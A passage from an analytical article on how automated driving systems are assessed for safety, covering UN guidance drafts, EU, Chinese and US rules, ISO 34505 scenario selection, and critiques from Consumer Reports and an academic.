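Much of the detail will be in a guidance document that explains the two UN texts without adding obligations. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed wording on how to judge the coverage of a manufacturer's tests. As GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises it, an assessor could consider the operational environment, the driving skills the ADS needs, the types of scenario, compliance with traffic rules, and how these depend on each other. According to a footnote, none of them can robustly document coverage alone.

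For example, a library could include every kind of road and weather in the ODD and test every basic skill, such as stopping for a stationary vehicle, without covering the rule that a car must stay stopped while a school bus's lights are flashing. Checking the library against traffic law would expose the gap. But all four checks start from written lists, so none would catch a scenario type missing from all four lists.

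A proposal from SAE, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation, would let assessors name scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request tests of them. Assessors could also vary the starting conditions, parameter ranges or assumptions about the environment, up to the edge of the ODD or beyond it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the purpose is to verify that the manufacturer's evidence is representative.

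This is close to testing with held-out scenarios, so its value depends on how much the manufacturer knows in advance. Under the proposal, the two sides would agree on the protocols for the extra tests, and the variations would have to suit the manufacturer's test tools. If the simulator cannot reproduce glare, an assessor who wants to test its effects will need to do so on a track or a road.

Another Commission proposal concerns what counts as "sufficient" testing of an ADS's fallback response, meaning what happens when the ADS can no longer operate normally. The proposed text encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios and justify the number. But according to GlobalAutoRegs, it removes references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size, which makes the guidance simpler and more flexible. A manufacturer could therefore justify 50 successful fallback tests without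 mentioning that, even if engineers had drawn them at random, they would show only that the failure rate is below about 6%.

None of this wording is final. The UN working party on automated vehicles considered a revised guidance document in September 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The September meeting record mentions amendments but does not describe them, so it is unclear whether the Commission's footnote or SAE's proposal survived.

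An amendment proposed on 10 June, shortly before the vote, would require manufacturers to document each simulation tool's scope and limitations, GlobalAutoRegs reports. This would help an assessor notice, for instance, that a manufacturer had validated a simulator for planning but was also using it for evidence about cameras. The amendment also refers to confirmatory track tests "when" they are conducted or required, which suggests that an assessor will not always need them. The Commission's proposed guidance would also let assessors run confirmatory tests in simulation, within the capability of the tool, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If an assessor used the manufacturer's own simulator, the tests would check the manufacturer's results but repeat any error in the simulator's model of the world.

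### China and the United States

China has turned the approach into a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026. GlobalAutoRegs gives its publication date as 30 July 2026 and says it will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. The standard covers cars, buses and lorries at Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when asked, and if they fail to respond, the ADS must bring the vehicle to a safer state. At Level 4, the ADS needs no such person within its ODD. China's representative told the UN working party in January that the national rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions.

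The United States is further from a binding rule. In January 2026, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for public comments on the UN draft, including whether its test procedures were feasible and whether they conflicted with existing American standards. The agency wanted the answers partly to inform "any future domestic actions" on ADS safety. The notice proposes no American performance standard or list of scenarios. If NHTSA later decides that the United States cannot adopt the global regulation, the country need only explain why to the World Forum in writing.

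For now, an American robotaxi company does not have to convince a federal authority that its scenario library is complete before it starts a service. NHTSA can investigate afterwards, as it did with the school buses. The company can therefore choose its own evidence, but the first outside examination of its scenario library may come after an incident.

### Choosing which scenarios to test

Under the legal texts, manufacturers choose which of a vast number of concrete scenarios to run. ISO 34505, published in 2025, gives them a method for choosing. According to its scope, as reproduced by the British standards body BSI, engineers evaluate scenarios by criteria such as frequency, criticality and complexity, then turn them into test cases. They also assess coverage and optimise the prioritised set of tests.

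A test case combines a concrete scenario with an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a platform to run on and an expected result. Writing these down forces engineers to make decisions they might otherwise overlook. For a stopped school bus, they would have to decide whether the expected result is "no collision" or "the car stays stopped until the signals end". The known incidents in Waymo's recall would pass the first criterion but fail the second.

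Prioritising scenarios is sensible when time is limited, but engineers who favour critical ones have to weight the results before estimating a failure rate. The standard makes this easier by treating frequency as a criterion.

### Objections to the safety-case approach

Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told NHTSA in February that a comparison with a hypothetical careful driver was a good foundation but needed objective criteria. It welcomed the safety case and wanted someone independent to evaluate it, warning that safety cases could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its system was safe enough. It also argued that a safety case should not excuse a manufacturer from meeting federal safety standards.

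This is not a demand for a return to fixed tests, but Consumer Reports did point to public support for one. In its December 2024 survey, 79% of American adults supported a "vision test" to show that an automated vehicle can detect and respond to people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver. Such a test would be useful because formal proofs and simple simulators are weakest at perception. But developers could easily overfit to the test if they knew the images or objects, so examiners would have to keep changing them.

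Consumer Reports also asked for exposure data, such as the miles driven with the ADS engaged, because crash counts mean little without them. For some failures, such as those involving school buses, mileage is too crude a measure, and regulators would need to know how often the vehicles encountered the relevant situation.

The UN framework relies heavily on reports from vehicles in service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and update their hazard analysis with what they learn. FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but called them the beginning of an evolving framework "rather than the definitive validation" of the technology.

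In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) is more critical of the EU regulation. He argues that European approval manages the uncertainties about an ADS after release, by adjusting both the technology and the rules, but never resolves them. Road testing and monitoring after sale blur the line between testing and deployment. He considers the result a real-world experiment on the public.

The text of the regulation supports much of Eriksson's argument. Under the regulation, the remaining risk counts as acceptable at entry into service, and monitoring data are supposed to support assumptions that a manufacturer has already relied on to get approval. But leaving some uncertainty unresolved isn't unique to European law, since no feasible amount of testing could establish a very low death rate before release. Eriksson's argument is stronger as an objection to how the public comes to bear the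 risk, because the risk also falls on people who, unlike passengers, never chose to get into a robotaxi, such as a cyclist in the next lane.

The EU's registration limit keeps the experiment small where it still applies, but it also slows the collection of evidence. If 1,500 vehicles each drove for 12 hours a day, they would need about four and a half years without a death to show that their death rate was below the 10⁻⁷ per hour in the regulation's footnote. A major software update during that time would weaken the evidence gathered before it.
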